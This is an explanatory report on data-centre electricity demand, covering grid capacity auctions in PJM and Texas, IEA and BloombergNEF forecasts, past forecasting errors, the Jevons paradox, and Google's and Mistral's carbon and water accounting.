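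In Texas, requests to connect large new customers rose from 63 GW to more than 230 GW in about a year. The state's main grid had never supplied more than about 85 GW at once, so supplying every project would take nearly three more grids of the same size. Traders evidently don't expect all the projects to be built, because in March 2026 the price of Texas power for delivery in later years was roughly flat through to 2030. The IEA attributes this partly to doubts about the requests and partly to how fast companies are building solar farms, wind farms and batteries there. Gas prices also affect these contracts, so they are only a rough guide to what traders think about data centres.

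In January 2026, PJM also cut its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because of stricter checks on planned data centres, Utility Dive reported. But it raised its forecast for the 2030s at the same time. In July, Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, reduced its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW.

PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers pay more when the forecast is too high. Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centres, and $6.2 billion of that was for sites that had not yet been built, according to Utility Dive. Some of these sites will open by the time the capacity year starts in June 2027, and the capacity bought for them will help keep their supply reliable. Customers will also have paid for capacity for the sites that have not opened, which they will not have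 needed.

PJM scheduled its next auction for December 2026, with a peak forecast of about 172 GW, up from 166 GW in the previous auction. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, objected in a letter that PJM would finish a new and probably lower forecast only two months after the auction (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). In November, advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to wait until it had cut data centres from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost customers billions (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

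Underestimating demand is also risky, because a power plant takes years to build while a data centre can open in one or two. But buying capacity from existing plants at the price cap does little to get new plants built sooner.

### Regulators and voters in 2026

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because every customer pays the same auction price.

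His remedy is to take new data centres out of the main auction. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), a new data centre would sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid. A data centre without a contract would buy from new plants in a separate auction or accept power cuts during shortages. Other customers would no longer pay if the data centre or the plant was not built. The plan would make data centres bear the costs they create, but because the wait for gas turbines is long, many would probably have to open late or accept interruptions.

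PJM preferred to buy about 6,800 MW itself in a single emergency purchase. In September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power markets, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. By November the purchase looked much less necessary. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

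State regulators have adopted large-load tariffs, which set special prices and contract terms for very big customers. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved one for Dominion that starts in 2027. New customers of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. A data centre that reserved 100 MW but drew 40 MW would pay for 85 MW of lines and 60 MW of power plants. Ohio approved a similar rule in 2025 for the utility AEP Ohio, whose list of data-centre requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. That suggests developers had never been certain about more than half of the capacity they requested.

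These tariffs deal well with the worst case in the worked example, when a utility builds for a customer who never comes. They do much less about the auction, because even if a Virginia tariff makes a data centre pay for its own power line, the data centre's demand can still raise the capacity price in New Jersey.

On 3 November 2026, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a national survey that summer by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults and 70% of those under 30 opposed new data centres in their area.

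When towns refuse data centres, customers elsewhere may benefit, because PJM will need less capacity if it expects fewer data centres. Maryland's consumer advocate cited the growing difficulty of getting local approval as one reason to expect a lower forecast. The benefit would be smaller if developers moved to another town in PJM, where their demand would push up the same capacity price, or burned gas on their own sites, as xAI does in Southaven.

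## Forecasting the world's data centre electricity

PJM's customers already pay for data centres that have been forecast but not built. Governments and utilities elsewhere also plan from forecasts, many of them relying on the IEA's. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how much electricity computers will use. In 1999 two American writers expected the digital economy to use half of the US grid's electricity within a decade, and in 2016 a US government laboratory expected data centres to use hardly any more electricity in 2020 than in 2014.

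### The count for 2025

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while the world's total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which are filled mainly with accelerators, rose by 50%.

AI-focused sites used 155 TWh in 2025, so they must have used a little over 100 TWh the year before. That increase of about 52 TWh was nearly three-quarters of the 70 TWh that all data centres added. Electricity use at the other data centres grew by about 6%. The 155 TWh is only an approximate figure for AI, because some models run in ordinary data centres and some accelerators do other work.

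The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres used 1.7% of it. The share is much higher in the United States, which has about half of the world's data centre capacity. The IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, estimated that American data centres used 45% of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, or about 185 TWh. If that share held in 2025, they used about 220 TWh that year, roughly 5% of the country's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory separately estimated 176 TWh, or 4.4%, for 2023, which is fairly consistent with the IEA-based figures.

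### Counting servers instead of meters

Nobody directly measures the electricity use of the whole data centre industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total for data centres. Even that figure is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to infer Amazon's electricity use from the company's water disclosures.

The IEA therefore starts from the equipment. An estimate of this kind takes four steps.

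1. Market researchers estimate how many servers manufacturers ship each year, and project shipments about five years ahead. The IEA uses figures from the research firm Omdia.
2. Adding up past shipments and subtracting the servers old enough to scrap gives the number in use.
3. Multiplying that number by the servers' average power and by the hours in a year gives the energy the computers use.
4. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and other overheads.

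The hardest number to find is the average power the servers draw. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship about 20 GW of servers with accelerators a year by 2030. At a PUE of 1.2, one year's shipments would use 126 TWh a year if the servers averaged 60% of their maximum power, and 84 TWh, a third less, if they averaged 40%.

Shipments are still a much better guide than developers' requests for power, which can count the same project more than once. The method is less reliable further ahead, because manufacturers know roughly what they will build only for the next few years. Beyond that, the forecast depends on assumptions about demand for AI.

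### The IEA's four cases

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA forecasts total electricity demand of 33,600 TWh that year, so data centres would use 2.8%, which the IEA rounds to 3%. They would account for just under a tenth of the growth in the world's demand, while factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning would add more.

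In the Base Case, AI-focused sites would use 465 of the 950 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025. That means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If these sites kept growing by 50% a year, they alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh that year.

The IEA expects a slowdown because the industry cannot get parts and power fast enough. Until 2027, memory makers can supply fast memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, which is close to what the Base Case needs. A new chip factory takes about two years to start producing, and electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive. Chip factories also need helium for cooling, and the war in the Middle East has disrupted supplies from Qatar, which produced about a third of the world's helium. In the United States, local opposition helped block or delay 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025.

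The other three cases change one or more of these assumptions:

- In Lift-Off, people take up AI faster and the shortages ease. In the 2025 version, data centre electricity tripled between 2024 and 2030. The IEA now thinks the shortages will keep this case closer to the Base Case until then.
- In Headwinds, AI companies struggle to earn enough, investment falls, and local objections and scarce power delay construction.
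- In High Efficiency, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but companies run smaller models and better software.

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts data centre electricity use at roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This is 5% above April's figure, though rounding may explain much of the gap. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains that the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges without such policies behind them. Evans also notes that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

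### Twice as much by 2035?

The energy research firm BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035. The IEA's 2025 report gives far lower figures for that year. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that demand in 2035 could differ from the central projection by as much as 45%, which would take it to about 4.4% of the world's electricity.

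| Forecast | Data centres in 2035 | Average growth a year from 485 TWh in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, Headwinds | about 700 TWh | 4% |
| IEA, High Efficiency | about 970 TWh | 7% |
| IEA, Base Case | about 1,200 TWh | 9% |
| IEA, Lift-Off | more than 1,700 TWh | 13% |
| BloombergNEF | 2,354 TWh | 17% |

BloombergNEF's figure is almost exactly what data centres would use if their consumption kept growing at the 2025 rate for ten years. In the Base Case, growth averages 14% a year until 2030 and then falls to about 5%. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about the years after 2030, for which neither can rely on manufacturers' order books.

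The forecasts also seem to be calculated differently. BloombergNEF describes its figure as almost four times the present level, which implies a starting point above 590 TWh, so it must include more than the IEA does or start from a later year. It also says 2,354 TWh would be 7% of the world's electricity in 2035, which implies a world total of around 33,600 TWh, the level the IEA expects in 2030. If world demand grew by 3% a year after 2030, the same data centres would use 6% of the world's electricity in 2035.

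Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation that pays for campaigns against coal and gas power, commissioned the BloombergNEF report. Its assumptions therefore deserve a close look, but the funding is not a reason to dismiss the number. The IEA has moved in the same direction and now thinks that new chip factories and power equipment, together with demand for agents and video, could push consumption after 2030 above its highest case.

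Growth could average 17% a year for a decade, but only if the shortages end soon and customers keep paying for more. The Base Case's drop to 5% a year also needs an explanation, because the IEA expects the physical limits to ease after 2030. A planner would do better to treat 1,200 TWh as a cautious central figure than as the midpoint of a range in which higher and lower outcomes are equally likely.

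### Half the grid by 2010

The best-known failed forecast in this field is from 1999. In the Forbes article *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and predicted that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the underlying figures the same year and found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure. By 2010 American data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. The forecast started from an inflated figure and assumed a growth rate that could not last, and it supported an argument for burning more coal.

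More careful forecasters were wrong too. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American data centres' electricity use would rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. The laboratory's own forecast was then too low. In 2016 it projected about 73 TWh for 2020, but its next report, in 2024, estimated that use had reached 76 TWh by 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

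The IEA's forecasting record is mixed. In early 2024 it forecast that data centres and cryptocurrencies would use a combined 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026. Data centres would use about 570 TWh in 2026 if they grew by 17% again. Cryptocurrencies used about 110 TWh in 2022, so the total is likely to fall inside the range but far below the top, which newspapers quoted most often. The 2025 forecast has done better so far, since growth in its first year matched the projection, but one year is a weak test of a forecast that runs to 2030.

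### Eight flat years

*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) appeared between the two Lawrence Berkeley reports, and many people cite it to show that alarm about computing is always overdone. It estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same period, the computing they did grew about 6.5-fold, measured in compute instances (the virtual or physical machines on which programs run).

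For both figures to be true, the energy per instance had to fall by about 20% a year. Several changes made that possible:

- Processors did more work per watt, and drew less power when idle.
- Software called virtualisation let one physical server do the work of several, so companies could switch off machines that had been sitting almost unused.
- Companies moved their computing out of small server rooms, where cooling could take as much power as the computers, and into large cloud data centres with a much lower PUE.

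The last two are hard to repeat. A company can move its servers out of the basement only once, and a building with a PUE of 1.1 has almost no overhead left to cut. Masanet and colleagues thought the remaining savings could absorb roughly one more doubling of computing, and urged governments to prepare for what came after.

Growth resumed soon after their study period ended. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) cites the IEA's estimate that consumption rose by 12% a year over five years. At that rate, 415 TWh in 2024 implies about 235 TWh in 2019, which fits with Masanet's 205 TWh for 2018. Lawrence Berkeley dates the return to growth in the United States to about 2017, when companies began to install large numbers of servers with GPUs.

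Electricity use began to rise because demand for computing grew faster, not because chips improved more slowly. Between 2010 and 2018, computing grew by about 26% a year while efficiency across the whole data centre improved by about 25% a year, so electricity use stayed almost flat. According to the IEA, the leading AI chips of the past decade have done 30% to 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, although the gains are uneven and gradually slowing. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 on chips that were perhaps a third more efficient, so the arithmetic they did must have roughly doubled in one year. That figure is rough because older chips stay in service and lower the average efficiency.

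### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain's coal use had risen after steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper steam power. The idea that efficiency can increase the total use of a resource is now called the Jevons paradox, and the IEA applies it to AI.

Whether it happens depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose engineers double the efficiency of a service and its price halves. If people then use 50% more of it, total energy falls by a quarter. If they use three times as much, energy rises by half. In general, when efficiency improves by a factor *e* and the price falls in proportion, use grows by *e* to the power *η*, where *η* (eta) measures how sensitive demand is to price. Total energy then changes by this factor:

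energy after ÷ energy before = *e*^(*η* − 1)

Energy use falls if *η* is below 1, stays the same if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. Economists call the lost savings the rebound. When the rebound exceeds the expected savings, as in Jevons's case, they call it backfire.

AI seems to be a clear example. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that the big model providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue in 2025 as a year earlier. If each user had done the same amount of work as before, electricity use would have fallen by 70%. Instead, AI-focused data centres used 50% more. On those figures, electricity per user halved while each user got about five times as much work out of the models. The calculation is crude, since these data centres also train models and serve advertising systems, but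 work per user clearly rose.

Efficiency may not have caused the growth. Jevons's argument depends on a fall in price, and electricity is only a small part of the price of AI, less than 1% for Simon Couch's coding agent. A chip that used half the power but cost the same would hardly change what customers pay. Prices have fallen because the advances that improved efficiency also let each expensive chip produce more tokens. People also use AI more because the models have become better, which would have raised demand even if prices had not fallen.

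While chips are scarce and manufacturers sell every accelerator they can make, electricity use depends on the number of chips and the power each one draws. During the shortage, a more efficient model lets the same chips serve more people but doesn't reduce electricity use. Once supply catches up, efficiency could reduce electricity use if demand is nearly satisfied, or raise it if cheaper tokens make more data centres worth building.

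AI use has therefore grown faster than efficiency, as Jevons described, but only part of his explanation clearly applies. It is easy to read too much into this pattern. Between 2010 and 2018, computing also grew slightly faster than efficiency, but few people saw a paradox because total electricity use hardly changed. Without efficiency gains, today's use of AI would need many times more electricity, but it would be unwise to count on them to bring the total down.

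The IEA's High Efficiency case assumes no rebound, meaning that better models and software save electricity while people use no more AI than in the Base Case. The gap in 2035 between the High Efficiency case (970 TWh) and the Base Case (1,200 TWh) is therefore close to the most that efficiency could save on these assumptions.

AI could also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA calculates that well-known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is more than even BloombergNEF expects data centres to use, although the saving includes fuel as well as electricity. Faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% that year, which might cancel the saving.

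### The puzzle of the ten billion queries

The IEA has pointed out that companies are building much more capacity than the AI use people see would require. Even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, 10 billion chat queries a day, about as many as the world's internet searches, would use 3.65 TWh a year, or 0.75% of what data centres used in 2025. A single site drawing an average of 420 MW could answer them all, while individual AI companies want tens of gigawatts.

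The table gives the number of tasks a day that would use up the 465 TWh the IEA expects AI-focused sites to need in 2030, to show how much heavier the work would have to be. The 100 Wh for an agent task is the rough whole-site estimate for an agent that reasons.

| Task | Energy | Tasks a day to use 465 TWh a year | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text question | 1 Wh | 1,270 billion | 150 |
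| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 270 billion | 32 |
| Agent task | 100 Wh | 13 billion | 1.5 |

Agents could plausibly carry out 13 billion tasks a day, which is only slightly more than the number of web searches, but people will not type an average of 150 questions a day each. Agents can start tasks without anybody typing and, as the IEA notes, can run continuously with no user waiting for a reply. Demand for them is therefore limited mainly by the value of their work, rather than by how fast people read and type, as it is for chat.

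Besides agents, model training and video generation could use some of the planned capacity. If ten developers each used 3.2 TWh a year on training and experiments, the rough estimate for the whole effort behind Grok 4, they would need 32 TWh, a fifth of what AI-focused sites used in 2025. A billion generated videos a day at 100 Wh each would take another 36 TWh a year. The rest could go to AI built into other services, or to chips that companies have installed before they have customers for them. These sums show only that the planned capacity could be filled.

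Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they will divide their planned capacity between training, chat, video and agents, and how they expect energy per request to change as agents spread. The IEA finds that no company that has published an energy figure for an ordinary prompt has also published this information.

The breakdown would matter to power grid planners. A company can pause a training run for an afternoon, or run it at a remote site with spare power, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds, even at the busiest hour. Agents could resemble either one, depending on whether somebody is waiting for the result. Without the breakdown, a grid operator has to assume that every new data centre will need its full power on the hottest day of the year.

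## Google's accounts of carbon and water

Google publishes yearly totals for its electricity, emissions and water, but not how it divides its electricity between training, chat and video. All three totals reached records in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Ernst & Young reported in its *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* that it found nothing in the main figures that needed correcting, although a review involves much less checking than an audit.

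| | 2025 | Change from 2024 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 43.6 TWh | +37% | about 3.5 times as much |
| Emissions that count towards Google's target | 14.5 million tonnes | +18% | +81% |
| From Google's own operations | 2.9 million tonnes | −2% | more than tripled |
| From its supply chain | 11.6 million tonnes | +25% | +62% |
| Water consumed | 41 billion litres | +34% | more than double the 2021 level |

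Data centres used 97% of the electricity. The supply-chain total comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026).

Google's computing became more efficient at the same time. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, and that by 2025 they did over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. Google estimates that efficiency and clean power together avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. The estimate compares Google with a hypothetical company that took none of these steps, but a company that pays for its own electricity would have bought more efficient chips anyway.

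Google aims to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030. The 81% rise implies that it emitted about 8 million tonnes in 2019, which makes the target about 4 million. To meet it, Google would have to cut its emissions by 72% in five years, and its supply chain alone now emits nearly three times the target.

Google has not withdrawn the goal. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, calls Google's climate goals "intentionally aspirational" and concedes that reaching them is getting harder. From 2030, Google also plans to count carbon removal. According to the news site ESG Dive, Google's contracts so far are for 1.38 million tonnes of removed carbon dioxide and just over a million tonnes' worth of other potent warming gases. Together they would cover less than a quarter of one year's gap.

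Amazon's emissions rose by 16% in 2025, and both Google and Amazon now emit more per dollar of revenue than they did a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*.

### One site, two totals

Google's operational emissions fell by 2% while its electricity use rose by 37%. This can happen because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard rulebook for company emissions, has two ways of counting purchased electricity.

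The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method calculates emissions from the power the company has contracted to buy. A wind farm earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a company that holds the certificate may count that much of its own electricity as clean.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW all year, or 876 GWh, from a grid that emits 363 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, about the average for Google's North American sites.

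- By location, the data centre emits 876 GWh × 363 g, or 318,000 tonnes.
- Its owner holds certificates for 90% of the electricity, roughly Google's share in North America. By the market method, only the other 88 GWh count, so the same data centre emits 32,000 tonnes.

The chips, and the power lines and power stations that supply them, are the same whether or not the owner buys certificates. An owner with certificates for all of its electricity could report zero carbon emissions from that electricity.

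Google's actual totals differ just as much. Worldwide, they were 15.1 million tonnes in 2025 by location and 2.8 million by market. For its North American sites, the figures were 11.7 and 0.8 million tonnes. In Asia-Pacific they were close, at 2.2 and 1.9 million tonnes, because Google could allocate renewable power to only 15% of its electricity there. Land for wind and solar farms is scarce in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

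Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell by 3% in 2025, but its location-based emissions must have risen by more than a third, roughly in line with its electricity use. The grids it uses emitted about 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 348 in 2025.

Google's target also leaves out some of its supply chain, such as certain purchases of food and services that it considers peripheral. These choices give three totals for the same company in the same year:

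| Method | Emissions in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google's target: market-based, part of the supply chain | 14.5 million tonnes |
| Market-based, full supply chain | 18.8 million tonnes |
| Location-based, full supply chain | 31.2 million tonnes |

The case for the market-based method is that it rewards companies for paying for new clean power. Developers need guaranteed income before they can build, and long contracts with companies like Google provide it. Google signed contracts for 12 GW in 2025, its largest annual total.

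The climate writer Ketan Joshi argues in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026) that local grids still have to generate more power to meet Google's demand, some of it from coal and gas, and that Google reveals too little about its contracts for anyone to judge their effect. The method can also count the same clean power twice. Once Google has claimed a wind farm's output, other customers on that grid should leave it out of their own average, but the data needed to do this exist only for Europe.

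The location-based total better reflects the emissions of the grids that power the chips today. It does not include credit for the wind and solar farms Google has helped pay for, so it understates what the company has done.

### Matching clean power hour by hour

Google has matched 100% of its yearly electricity use with renewable energy for nine years in a row. Under this claim, Google can buy surplus power in one region to make up for a shortage in another. About a quarter of the matched power is renewable electricity that was already in the grids Google uses. In the market-based calculation, which works region by region, Google allocates renewable power to only 83% of its electricity.

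Annual matching also ignores the time of day. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that generates 300 MWh an hour for eight hours. The daily totals are equal, so the owner can claim a 100% match. But the solar farm covers only eight of the data centre's 24 hours of use, or 33%. If the grid is 30% carbon-free for the other 16 hours, the carbon-free share of the data centre's electricity rises to 53%.

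Google also publishes this hourly figure. Its data centres ran on 61% carbon-free electricity in 2019, according to Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023). S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that the share was 66% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, with only 13% in Asia-Pacific. Google needed a great deal of new clean power to hold the share almost steady while demand grew by 37%, but it is still well short of its goal of 100% by 2030.

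In 2025 Google began using granular certificates, which record the hour when a plant generated the power. A proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would move other companies towards hourly matching, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). The change would make solar contracts less valuable on their own and favour batteries, geothermal plants and nuclear plants, which can supply power at night. Few granular certificates are on sale yet. Google has not ruled out using gas for new data centres in the short term.

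### The 0.03 grams per prompt

Elsworth and colleagues put the emissions of Google's median Gemini text prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh, at 0.03 grams. They multiplied that energy by the market-based figure for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and added 0.010 grams, nearly all of it for making the chips and servers. The table repeats the calculation using the other two ways of counting emissions. The hourly row is a rough estimate that assumes the 34% of Google's power that was not carbon-free emitted 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, about as much as a gas turbine emits.

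| Method | Electricity | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.03 g |
| Hourly | 0.041 g | 0.010 g | 0.05 g |
| Location-based | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.09 g |

Google's published carbon figure for a short text answer is about a third of the location-based figure of 0.09 grams. Emissions are small by either method, since a petrol car that emits 170 grams per kilometre produces 0.09 grams in about half a metre. An agent task that used 150 Wh would emit far more, about 52 grams on the same grids, which is as much as the car emits in 300 metres.

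The accounting method also affects the progress Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues found that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year, through a 33-fold fall in energy use, a 1.4-fold fall in market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour and a similar fall in the hardware's share. The grids themselves became only 6% cleaner, so location-based accounting would have shown a fall of about 35-fold, nearly all of it from using less energy.

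### Where the water goes

AI uses water in three main places. The first is the data centre, where cooling towers can evaporate about 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat. Google's data centres consumed an average of 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour their computers used in 2024, so evaporation probably removed most of their heat. Google defends evaporative cooling because it saves electricity.

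Power stations use water too. Most coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, boil water to drive a turbine and evaporate more to cool the steam. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost none. Chip factories use very pure water to rinse silicon wafers many times.

Elsworth and colleagues counted only the first. They multiplied the 0.22 Wh that the computers used for the median prompt by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which gives about 0.25 mL. Their published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.26 mL, or five drops.

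Other published figures are far higher. Pengfei Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used 10 to 50 mL of water per medium-length answer. Their estimate included the water that power stations evaporate, and GPT-3 was a much less efficient model. The next table shows how much of the gap these two differences explain. It assumes that power stations evaporate 3 litres per kilowatt-hour and that an older model uses 4 Wh per answer, the amount Luccioni and colleagues measured for BLOOM.

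| Answer | Cooling water only | Cooling and power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median prompt, 0.24 Wh | 0.25 mL | 1 mL |
| Older model, 4 Wh | 4.6 mL | 17 mL |

The result in the bottom right corner is almost 70 times the one in the top left, and it falls within Li's range. Google's 0.26 mL is the cooling water for a short answer in 2025, while Li's 10 to 50 mL is most of the water for an answer from an older model, so both can be right. Quoting either as "the water used by an AI query" is misleading.

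Gemini prompts also account for very little of Google's total water consumption. Assuming a billion prompts a day, cooling would consume 95 million litres of water a year. Google's data centres consumed about 40 billion litres in 2025, roughly 400 times as much. The rest went to other work, including search, video, cloud customers, training and heavier AI tasks.

### Why the place matters more than the total

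Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but the effect of using water depends on the local supply. Google is one of the few companies that publish water use for each site. Its data centres in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed 5.1 billion litres in 2025, more than those at any other named location, while its site in Henderson, Nevada, consumed 0.9 billion. Council Bluffs is beside the Missouri River, but Henderson is in a desert and draws on Lake Mead, so Henderson's water use may well be the greater concern.

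Timing matters as well, because cooling towers evaporate most on hot days, when homes and farms also need more water.

Google can avoid most of this water use by cooling its data centres with air. Its site in Mesa, Arizona, consumed 37 million litres, less than 1% of the Council Bluffs figure. Elsworth and colleagues report that new Google data centres in places with severe water stress will normally use air cooling. Google also designed its new data centre in Horndal, Sweden, to be air-cooled after residents worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* (2026). Air cooling uses more electricity, and if that comes from a power station in the same dry region, some of the water saving is lost.

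Google also pays for projects that return water to rivers and aquifers. In 2025, its 165 projects in 97 watersheds replenished about 29 billion litres, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. It aims to reach 120% by 2030. *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities*, published by Koley and Townsend in November 2026, repeated the plan to replenish more water than Google consumes and invited information on possible projects. A global percentage is a poor measure of success, though, because restoring a wetland in one river basin doesn't help a town that draws its water from another. A more useful measure would be the balance between consumption and replenishment in each watershed where Google evaporates water.

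### The emissions of making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from making chips, servers and buildings rather than running them. Google combines its emissions from capital goods, such as servers and data centres, with those from the devices it sells. The total for 2025 was 9 million tonnes, and Google describes the devices' share as immaterial.

Under the market-based method, manufacturing the equipment emitted about three times as much carbon as generating the electricity to run it. Under the location-based method, generating the electricity emitted 1.7 times as much as manufacturing the equipment. People who disagree about whether building or running AI does more damage may be using different accounting methods.

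Hardware makes up only 30% of the market-based emissions of a Gemini prompt, far less than its share of the company's total. One reason is that companies report a server's manufacturing emissions in full in the year they buy it, while Elsworth and colleagues spread them over the server's life. A company buying equipment as fast as Google therefore reports higher emissions under the first method. The prompt figure also leaves out the data centre buildings.

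Roughly half of Google's supply-chain emissions come from electricity its suppliers use, much of it on Asian grids with little clean power. Google has less control over these emissions than over its own contracts, and its figures for them are less certain. Data from suppliers and other partners cover only about 7% of the emissions from capital goods, and Google estimates the rest from models, databases and spending.

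### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

A life-cycle analysis follows a product from raw materials to disposal. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) applies this method to Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. According to Willison's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. The study covers greenhouse gases, water and the depletion of natural resources, and includes both computing and equipment manufacturing, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*.

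Mistral's emissions total of 20,400 tonnes covers both training and 18 months of use, so it can't be compared directly with training estimates such as Grok 4's. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, emitted 1.14 grams and consumed 45 mL of water. At that rate, it would take 18 billion answers to emit 20,400 tonnes, which is how many prompts ChatGPT answers in about a week.

Mistral's answer emitted 38 times as much as Google's median prompt and consumed more than 170 times as much water. Several differences between the studies push in the same direction:

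- Mistral measured an answer of fixed length from its largest model at the time. Google's median prompt probably went to a small model.
- Mistral's study covers the whole life cycle, while Google counted only cooling water and left out the manufacture of buildings.
- Google subtracted its clean power contracts. Without them, its figure would be 0.09 grams and the gap in emissions would shrink to about twelvefold.

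Google's chips are probably busier too. Nobody has published enough to show how much of the gap each cause explains. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* reports that Mistral calls its own results a rough estimate, because no established standard exists for such studies. Google's study is more precise but covers a smaller part of the problem. Neither study is much use to a buyer choosing between models until both companies measure the same thing.

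Mistral's third category matters most for discarded hardware. Chips and servers contain metals that take a lot of mining and refining, and carbon figures hardly reflect their loss. Google's operational waste, for example, accounts for only 9,000 tonnes of its emissions. The company says it kept 88% of the waste from its own data centres out of landfill and incinerators in 2025. That percentage does not show how many servers it scrapped or how many working parts it reused.

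### Two per cent of the power sector's emissions

The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. The gas plants that American developers have planned for data centres would emit about 180 million tonnes a year if all were built.

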